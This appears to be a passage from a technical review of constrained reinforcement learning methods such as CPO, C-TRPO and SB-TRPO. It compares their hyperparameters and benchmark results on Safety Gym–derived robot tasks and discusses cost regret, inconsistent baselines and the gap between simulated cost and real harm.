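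The trust-region size $\delta$ has opposite effects on policies that start under and over the cost limit. When the policy in the example starts 0.05 under the limit, shrinking the radius from 0.2 to 0.05 lets CPO take the full TRPO step, so the constraint doesn't reduce the return, although the step raises it by only 0.071. When the policy starts 0.10 over the limit, CPO with the smaller radius needs two updates that only lower cost, and the return falls by 0.1. With the larger radius, CPO corrects the same violation in one update and raises the return by 0.073.

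In C-TRPO, the barrier strength $\beta$ controls how quickly the policy approaches the limit. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, values above 1 reduced the return of a simulated ant, and noise in the barrier estimate explains only part of this. Judging by the formula, another cause is slower progress when the gradients align near the end of training. The largest rise in cost per update is then roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt\beta$ with either barrier, so quadrupling $\beta$ roughly halves the speed of the final approach. When the gradients in the example are 45° apart, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 100 lowers the gain by less than 0.001 with the logarithmic barrier and by about 0.005 with $u\log u$. A recovery threshold below the limit also worked better in the ant experiment, possibly because C-TRPO's estimates are more reliable for policies with some margin.

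SCA's $\tau$ sets both the step length and how conservative the cost surrogate is. In the example, raising $\tau$ from 1.25 to 10 reduces the gain from 0.200 to 0.066 and the remaining margin from 0.050 to 0.023. A more conservative surrogate can leave less margin after the step because the step also turns back towards the reward gradient. Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem allows any fixed positive $\tau$, so it does not help a designer choose one.

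SB-TRPO's safety bias $\omega$ has the most direct effect. At $\omega=1$ and a zero limit, its ideal update becomes CPO's, including the recovery phase. Kanwar and colleagues varied $\omega$ between 0.6 and 0.9 and found a nearly linear trade-off, with higher values giving safer policies and lower rewards. They conclude that the method is not overly sensitive to this setting, but another of their experiments makes that doubtful. The main version of SB-TRPO estimates advantages from observed totals. Switching to generalized advantage estimation with a critic, at the same $\omega=0.75$, had a large effect on a car driving to goals among hazards:

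| Advantage estimate | $\omega$ | Safe reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed totals | 0.75 | 1.4 | 66% |
| With a critic | 0.75 | 5.9 | 40% |
| With a critic | 0.80 | 2.3 | 62% |

With the critic, raising $\omega$ by only 0.05 cut the safe reward by more than half. The right value of $\omega$ therefore depends on the estimator and has to be tuned again when the estimator changes.

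Any method can aim below a positive constraint limit. Near a constrained optimum, lowering the target by a small amount reduces the best achievable return by about that amount times the Lagrange multiplier. If each hazard step earns the robot one unit of return, lowering the target from 25 to 20 hazard steps reduces its return by five units. The same change reduces return very little in a task where hazards bring little reward.

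Cost shaping sets this margin indirectly, so the resulting loss of return is harder to predict. Achiam and colleagues gave the predicted probability of danger a weight of 1 in most tasks where they used shaping, but 0.01 in Ant-Gather. An Ant-Gather episode lasts 500 steps, so with a weight of 1, an average predicted probability of just 1% per step would add 5 to the cost, which is 25 times the limit. Their comparison with and without shaping measured cost, so it shows the benefit of the margin but not how much return was lost.

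For primal-dual methods, the initial multiplier can matter long after training starts. In the two-parameter example, a multiplier of 1,000 produces a step almost identical to a recovery step, and the return falls by 0.2. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000. With their learning rate of 0.01 and a limit of 5 in Point-Circle, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.05 per update, so it would need at least 20,000 updates to reach zero.

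## What safe-control benchmarks show

The two-parameter example compares single updates. To compare whole training runs, researchers use shared suites of simulated robot tasks. Most of these suites derive from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### The test suites

Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and drives, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal it travels to a series of places, in Button it presses the highlighted button, and in Push it moves a box to a target. The robot incurs costs for entering hazards, touching fragile vases, and hitting pillars or objects that move. Level 2 of each task has more obstacles than level 1. Episodes typically last 1,000 steps, and the usual cost limit is 25.

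The software that connected Safety Gym to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, received no updates after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium* and added a racing car, an ant and several tasks. In the new velocity tasks, walking and swimming robots earn reward for moving fast but incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit. The researchers also adjusted the Point and Car models, which used to oscillate too much, so scores from the 2019 suite are not directly comparable with newer ones. Their companion library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms, which they tested on 54 environments, some with several robots or with camera images as the only input.

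OmniSafe, a separate library, provides the broadest set of scores. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* lists results for 20 algorithms on eight navigation tasks and six velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Each algorithm trains for 10 million steps. By default, each update uses 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes, so training takes 500 updates.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is designed to isolate the effect of the constraint method. All eight of its algorithms use TRPO to maximize reward, with the same network size and training procedure. The algorithms include CPO, PCPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and a TRPO version of IPO. The suite also has robot arms and drones, seven types of task and eight types of constraint.

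Two of GUARD's methods correct individual actions instead of changing the policy update. One of them, the safety layer, replaces a proposed action $a^{\text{ref}}$ with the nearest action that it predicts to be safe:

$$a^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_a\tfrac12\|a-a^{\text{ref}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_{t-1}+w(s_t)^\top a\le d_{\text{step}}.$$

Here $C_{t-1}$ is the cost of the previous step, $w(s_t)$ is a learned estimate of how the action changes the cost, and $d_{\text{step}}$ is a limit on each step's cost. This small convex problem has a closed-form solution when there is only one constraint.

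The usual cost limit of 25 is much stricter in some tasks than in others. According to OmniSafe, a Point robot trained by TRPO without constraints incurs a cost of 46 on the level-1 Goal task, so the cost must fall by 46% to meet the limit. On level 2, the unconstrained cost is 202 and the required reduction is 88%. For the ant with a speed limit, the figures are 933 and 97%.

### CPO against Lagrangian methods

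In the 2019 Safety Gym benchmark, Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO kept to the cost limit more reliably than CPO. Achiam later acknowledged that this contradicted the 2017 experiments, in which CPO had controlled cost better than a primal-dual method. Belouadah and colleagues still cite the benchmark as evidence that simple first-order methods can match or beat trust-region methods.

OmniSafe's newer scores are mostly consistent with that finding on navigation tasks, but not on velocity tasks. Each table cell lists the reward, then the cost.

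| Method | PointGoal1 | PointGoal2 | CarButton1 | AntVelocity | HalfCheetahVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no limit | 27.2 / 45.9 | 25.6 / 202.3 | 22.0 / 343.2 | 6,027 / 933.5 | 6,491 / 734.3 |
| CPO | 20.5 / 28.8 | 2.5 / 40.8 | 0.8 / 37.9 | 3,099 / 14.1 | 2,786 / 4.7 |
| PCPO | 18.6 / 23.0 | 1.1 / 51.9 | 0.4 / 40.5 | 2,257 / 10.4 | 1,678 / 19.1 |
| FOCOPS | 15.0 / 33.7 | 2.2 / 37.9 | 0.2 / 31.8 | 3,184 / 14.8 | 2,965 / 2.4 |
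| CUP | 14.4 / 19.0 | 1.1 / 107.3 | 1.5 / 103.2 | 3,216 / 18.3 | 2,851 / 4.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.5 / 23.0 | 4.6 / 26.0 | −0.4 / 37.5 | 3,042 / 19.5 | 2,885 / 9.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0 / 25.8 | 2.0 / 41.2 | 0.3 / 55.5 | 3,262 / 12.1 | 2,946 / 3.4 |

Across all 14 tasks, the contrast between navigation and velocity is even clearer:

| Method | Navigation tasks within the limit, of 8 | Average navigation cost | Velocity tasks within the limit, of 6 |
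|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0 | 40 | 6 |
| PCPO | 1 | 43 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 34 | 5 |
| CUP | 1 | 79 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 29 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 33 | 5 |

CPO meets the cost limit on every velocity task but on none of the eight navigation tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian has a lower cost than CPO on seven of the navigation tasks, and on four of those seven it also earns more reward. It still exceeds the limit on six navigation tasks, three of them by less than two hazard steps.

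Velocity tasks are probably easier because a robot directly controls its speed and can obey the limit by slowing down. In the navigation tasks, obstacles are in new positions each episode, and collisions are sparse and hard for the cost critic to predict. Results on the velocity tasks therefore provide little evidence about the errors that make CPO's surrogate unreliable.

PCPO earns less reward than CPO on 13 of the 14 tasks. This agrees with the two-parameter example.

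The choice of reward optimizer can matter as much as the choice of constraint-handling method. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian both use an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, but they earn rewards of 13.3 and 27.0, respectively, on the level-1 Goal task for the Car robot. CPO, which is also built on TRPO, earns 25.5. Comparing only CPO and PPO-Lagrangian would mix up the two effects, a problem GUARD avoids by using a shared TRPO update.

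None of these methods does well on the harder navigation tasks, and all of them are beaten by a simpler approach in OmniSafe, a version of TRPO that ends an episode once its cost reaches the limit. On PointGoal2 it earns a reward of 8.6 at a cost of exactly 25, compared with 4.6 for TRPO-Lagrangian, the best of the six methods in the table. It also earns more than all six on CarGoal2 and the four Button tasks, without exceeding the limit on any of them. Stopping early is an option for a wheeled robot that can halt safely after 25 hazard steps, but not for a drone in flight. Where it is an option, there is little reason to use a constrained method that earns less reward at a higher cost.

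### Violations during training

These scores measure only the trained policy, so they don't show how many violations a robot committed while learning. *Embedding Safety into RL* also reports cost regret, which makes it the most useful comparison for safety during training. It compares C-TRPO with nine other methods on four navigation and four velocity tasks, using five random seeds and 10 million steps per run. The table gives the reward, final cost and cost regret for three of the tasks.

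| Method | PointGoal | CarButton | AntVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 20.9 / 29.6 / 2,460 | 1.0 / 36.8 / 6,300 | 3,099 / 18.8 / 244 |
| CPO | 20.4 / 28.2 / 2,532 | 1.1 / 33.5 / 6,067 | 3,107 / 25.1 / 1,324 |
| PCPO | 18.8 / 28.9 / 2,674 | 0.1 / 41.4 / 7,334 | 1,710 / 17.7 / 251 |
| P3O | 5.7 / 17.1 / 1,215 | 0.2 / 40.9 / 12,134 | 3,123 / 21.2 / 11 |
| FOCOPS | 17.6 / 33.7 / 5,918 | 1.9 / 33.0 / 11,359 | 2,942 / 28.1 / 2,258 |
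| CUP | 22.4 / 45.2 / 11,716 | 2.3 / 71.5 / 23,726 | 3,092 / 25.1 / 3,161 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.5 / 28.4 / 4,095 | 0.0 / 24.4 / 10,343 | 3,002 / 20.8 / 2,774 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9.4 / 22.5 / 5,136 | 0.3 / 39.2 / 22,554 | 3,211 / 28.9 / 1,768 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 6.1 / 21.8 / 2,234 | −1.2 / 23.8 / 3,256 | 3,205 / 26.2 / 1,417 |

Final cost and cost regret can rank methods in opposite orders. On CarButton, TRPO-Lagrangian ends just below the limit and C-TRPO ends well above it, but TRPO-Lagrangian accumulates 64% more regret. If the run had 500 updates, TRPO-Lagrangian's average excess over the limit would be about 21 hazard steps per episode. On this evidence, TRPO-Lagrangian looks better for training in simulation and deploying only the final policy, and C-TRPO looks better if the robot has to learn in the real world, although neither method achieves much reward.

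The regret figures also support part of the original case for CPO. CPO has lower regret than both Lagrangian methods on all eight tasks, although its final policies exceed the limit on five tasks (two of them by less than one hazard step) and TRPO-Lagrangian's exceed it on one. This pattern fits the lag of an ordinary multiplier, which adds regret early on, and CPO's estimation errors, which persist to the end. It also helps reconcile the 2017 and 2019 findings. PID control removes much of CPO's advantage. PPO with a PID multiplier has lower regret than CPO on three tasks, though it earns far less reward on two of them.

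C-TRPO improves on CPO mainly in the velocity tasks, where it reduces regret by 82% for the ant, 91% for the half-cheetah and 70% for the hopper, with almost the same reward. It also reduces regret by 35% in a navigation task where a racing car drives in a circle. But the two methods differ by less than 4% on the other three navigation tasks, and C-TRPO's regret is higher for the humanoid, at 186 against CPO's 117. C-TRPO's barrier relies on an estimate of the constraint margin, so it plausibly helps least where that estimate is noisiest.

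*Embedding Safety into RL* describes C-TRPO as safe at the end of training, based on an average over all eight tasks that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. But C-TRPO's final cost is over the limit on PointGoal, CarButton and PointPush, three of the four navigation tasks. A low cost for the humanoid offsets a violation by the car, so the average can be within the limit even when the cost on some tasks is over it.

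The same paper attributes P3O's low regret to a sacrifice of reward, which fits the navigation tasks but not the velocity tasks. On PointGoal, a navigation task, P3O's reward is 5.7 and C-TRPO's is 20.9. In the velocity tasks, P3O's reward is either higher than C-TRPO's or within about 2% of it, and its regret is lower on three of the four. A fixed penalty, with no Fisher matrix or recovery step, is therefore a strong competitor when cost is easy to predict.

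Sampling noise also adds to measured regret. With the noise assumed in earlier examples, a policy whose true cost stays at exactly 25 has no true regret, but its measured regret grows by about 2.7 per update, to more than 1,300 after 500 updates. This could account for half of the regret that C-TRPO and CPO show on PointGoal. It would matter much less on AntVelocity, where P3O's total regret of 11 shows that the noise can be small.

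### Aiming for zero cost

Kanwar and colleagues set the limit to zero and compared SB-TRPO with 11 methods from SafePO on six level 2 navigation tasks and two velocity tasks. They used five seeds, with 20 million steps per run. The table gives the safe reward and, in brackets, the percentage of episodes without a violation.

| Method | Point Goal | Point Button | Car Goal | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
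| SB-TRPO | 1.6 (68%) | 0.9 (47%) | 1.4 (66%) | 860 (100%) |
| CPO | −1.3 (86%) | −2.4 (76%) | −0.73 (82%) | 880 (100%) |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 (88%) | −1.8 (76%) | −1.9 (89%) | 17 (82%) |
| C3PO | −0.04 (86%) | −0.3 (76%) | −0.25 (86%) | 1,300 (79%) |
| PCPO | −1.3 (81%) | −1.6 (76%) | −0.75 (77%) | 460 (72%) |
| FOCOPS | 2.2 (34%) | 1.3 (15%) | 1.6 (27%) | 970 (100%) |
| CUP | 0.95 (15%) | 0.08 (3%) | 0.93 (15%) | 1,000 (72%) |
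| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 (79%) | −0.44 (62%) | 0.23 (75%) | 72 (60%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 (47%) | 0.58 (18%) | 1.2 (45%) | 510 (58%) |

SB-TRPO is the only method that earns a clearly positive safe reward on Point Goal and Car Goal while avoiding violations in most episodes. CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO violate less often but make negative progress. FOCOPS earns more, but most of its episodes include a violation.

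Kanwar and colleagues conclude that only SB-TRPO consistently achieves the best practical balance between reward and safety. Their criterion is generous, since a method counts as best if it has either the highest safe reward among methods with at least 50% violation-free episodes or the highest share of such episodes among methods with a positive safe reward. SB-TRPO meets the second condition on Point Button even though more than half of its episodes include a violation. On the hopper, SB-TRPO, FOCOPS and CPO all complete every episode without a violation. FOCOPS and CPO earn slightly more reward, though the differences are well within the variation between seeds.

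The right balance between reward and safety also depends on how harmful a violation is. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO averages 18 units of cost per episode, about twice as many as CPO or C-TRPO. A robot that makes no progress is the better choice if each unit is a collision with a person.

When returns are negative, safe reward can favour policies that violate constraints, because it counts any episode with a violation as zero. Safety-Gymnasium adds a reward for moving towards the goal, so a robot that moves away can end with a negative total. A policy that returns −2 in every episode has a safe reward of −2 if it never violates a constraint, but −1 if it violates one in half of its episodes. The paper also reports reward and cost separately, which avoids this problem.

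### FCPO, CSPO and measures of recovery

FCPO and CSPO are first-order methods from 2026. Sun and colleagues report that FCPO beat their baselines in both return and constraint satisfaction on most tasks. Belouadah and colleagues report that CSPO recovered from violations faster than primal-dual and penalty methods and earned higher returns under the constraint. Each group tested its own method, and OmniSafe's independent scores include neither. The evidence for them is therefore weaker than for CPO or FOCOPS, which several groups have tested.

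The two papers from 2025 and 2026 also describe CPO differently. Sun and colleagues say that it converges robustly in practice, whereas *Embedding Safety into RL* says that it tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. CPO's regret better supports the second description, at least on navigation tasks.

The CSPO paper proposes three measures of what happens after a violation. Time to safety is how long the policy takes to become feasible again, reward preservation is how much reward it keeps while recovering, and violation frequency is how often it breaks the limit during training. These describe how quickly a violation is corrected, while cost regret combines that speed with the size of the violation. Violation frequency counts small and large excesses equally. Suppose two runs each have 500 updates. One exceeds the limit by 1 unit on 200 updates, which gives a violation frequency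 of 40% and a regret of 200. The other exceeds it by 50 units on 10 updates, which gives a frequency of 2% and a regret of 500. Which run is safer depends on whether harm grows with the amount of cost, so both numbers are worth reporting.

### Baselines that change between papers

A new method's advantage depends on how well the older methods perform in the same experiment, and their scores vary considerably between papers. Some baselines are stable. CPO gets a reward of 20.5 at a cost of 28.8 on PointGoal1 in OmniSafe's results, and 20.4 at a cost of 28.2 on PointGoal in *Embedding Safety into RL*. The close match suggests that the second task is also level 1. Other baselines vary so much that the same method can appear safe in one paper and unsafe in another. The cells again give reward and cost.

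| Baseline and task | OmniSafe | Other paper |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS, HalfCheetahVelocity | 2,965 / 2.4 | 2,998 / 36.9 in *Embedding Safety into RL* |
| CUP, HalfCheetahVelocity | 2,851 / 4.3 | 2,917 / 40.7 in *Embedding Safety into RL* |
| CUP, PointGoal | 14.4 / 19.0 | 22.4 / 45.2 in *Embedding Safety into RL* |
| PPO-Lagrangian, HopperVelocity | 962 / 14.0 | 240 / 38.8 in *Embedding Safety into RL* |
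| FOCOPS, PointButton2 | 2.4 / 17.9 | 9.9 / 88 in Kanwar and colleagues, with a limit of zero |

The last row is the strangest because FOCOPS incurs almost five times as much cost with a limit of zero as with a limit of 25. A stricter limit should lower the cost, so the limit cannot explain the difference. The experiments also differ in software, settings and training time. Kanwar and colleagues average the last 50 episodes of training, while OmniSafe evaluates the policy after training, which could add to the discrepancy if the robot explores less during evaluation.

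Even without a cost limit, implementations of the same algorithm can give very different results. OmniSafe compares its version of TRPO with those in two other libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On the swimming task, the three versions reach returns of 105, 37 and 259. Few reported differences between constrained methods are as large as this sevenfold gap. A 10% gain over a baseline from another library is therefore poor evidence that a new update rule is better.

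Researchers also know their own method best and have more chances to tune it. C-TRPO's designers picked its barrier by its test results, and CSPO's designers set $\alpha$ separately for locomotion and navigation. Kanwar and colleagues used one safety bias for SB-TRPO throughout, which is good practice, but they studied its effect on two of the tasks in their main comparison. They ran the baselines with SafePO's default settings, and it is unclear whether these suit a limit of zero. They also tested CPO and C-TRPO without critics, to match SB-TRPO, and found no clear effect.

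Each of these studies uses about five seeds, so a single failed run can change the result substantially. C-TRPO's reward for the hopper is 1,669, but the lower end of its confidence interval is about 829. The reported spreads are also sometimes hard to interpret. OmniSafe reports a cost of 31.7 ± 93.5 for FOCOPS on CarGoal1. Five non-negative seed averages with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 71, so the spread must include variation between individual episodes. CPO's cost of 32.7 ± 3.3 on CarGoal2 looks far too steady for individual episodes with random layouts. If the two spreads measure different things, comparing them cannot show that CPO is more consistent.

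Kanwar and colleagues left out several methods that switch between reward and cost because the code for those methods was not public. They also note that some studies modify the environments, for example by giving the robot more informative observations, so raw scores from those studies can't be compared directly with the others.

### From simulated cost to real harm

A limit of 25 permits a robot to spend 2.5% of an episode in hazards. Kanwar and colleagues argue that such an allowance makes sense for wear or energy use, but that no catastrophic failure is acceptable. A score within the benchmark limit shows that a method can restrict time in hazards, but not whether it can avoid collisions entirely.

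Training a real robot on PointGoal with C-TRPO for ten million steps would take 10,000 episodes, or more than 11 days of continuous driving at ten actions per second. The limit alone would allow 250,000 hazard steps, and the regret of 2,460, with 20 episodes in each update, would add about 49,000 more. Hazard steps are harmless in a simulator, where a hazard is only a marked area on the floor, but few real robots would survive this many.

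The simulators also simplify the physics of failure. Zhao and colleagues criticise Safety Gym because it models contact only in a basic way and leaves out complex robots such as drones and arms. Ji and colleagues expect training to move from simulation to the real world because some situations, such as people and AI sharing control, are hard to simulate. Few of the studies described here used real robots, and the one that tested TRC and CPO on a real robot still trained them in simulation.

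### Successive convex approximation on these suites

SCA methods have barely appeared on these benchmarks. They are absent from the 20 algorithms in OmniSafe's results, the eight in GUARD, the ten in *Embedding Safety into RL* and the 12 that Kanwar and colleagues tested. The main evidence comes from Safety Gym's box-pushing task, where Wang and colleagues' SLDAC beat CPO. But SLDAC also had task-specific tuning and reused old data, so the result shows that SCA can work on this kind of task, but not that its convex surrogates are better than CPO's. None of the studies discussed here compares SCA with trust-region methods under equal conditions.

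SCP over planned actions is just as hard to compare with other methods. Younger's planner drove the Point robot through both Goal tasks, but it learned from a fixed dataset and its episodes ended at the first violation. Its scores are therefore not comparable to those of a policy that trains for 10 million steps and then completes full episodes.

A fair test of SCA against CPO would use the same critics, number of environment steps and tuning effort for both. It would also need a different definition of cost regret, because the usual one adds one term per update. If SCA updates its policy after every episode, it makes 10,000 updates in a run where CPO makes 500, so the same average violation would produce 20 times as much regret. Weighting each term by the number of episodes its policy ran would remove this bias. Final cost alone would be a poor substitute, because SCA's small steps correct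 violations slowly and most of the difference between the methods may arise during training.
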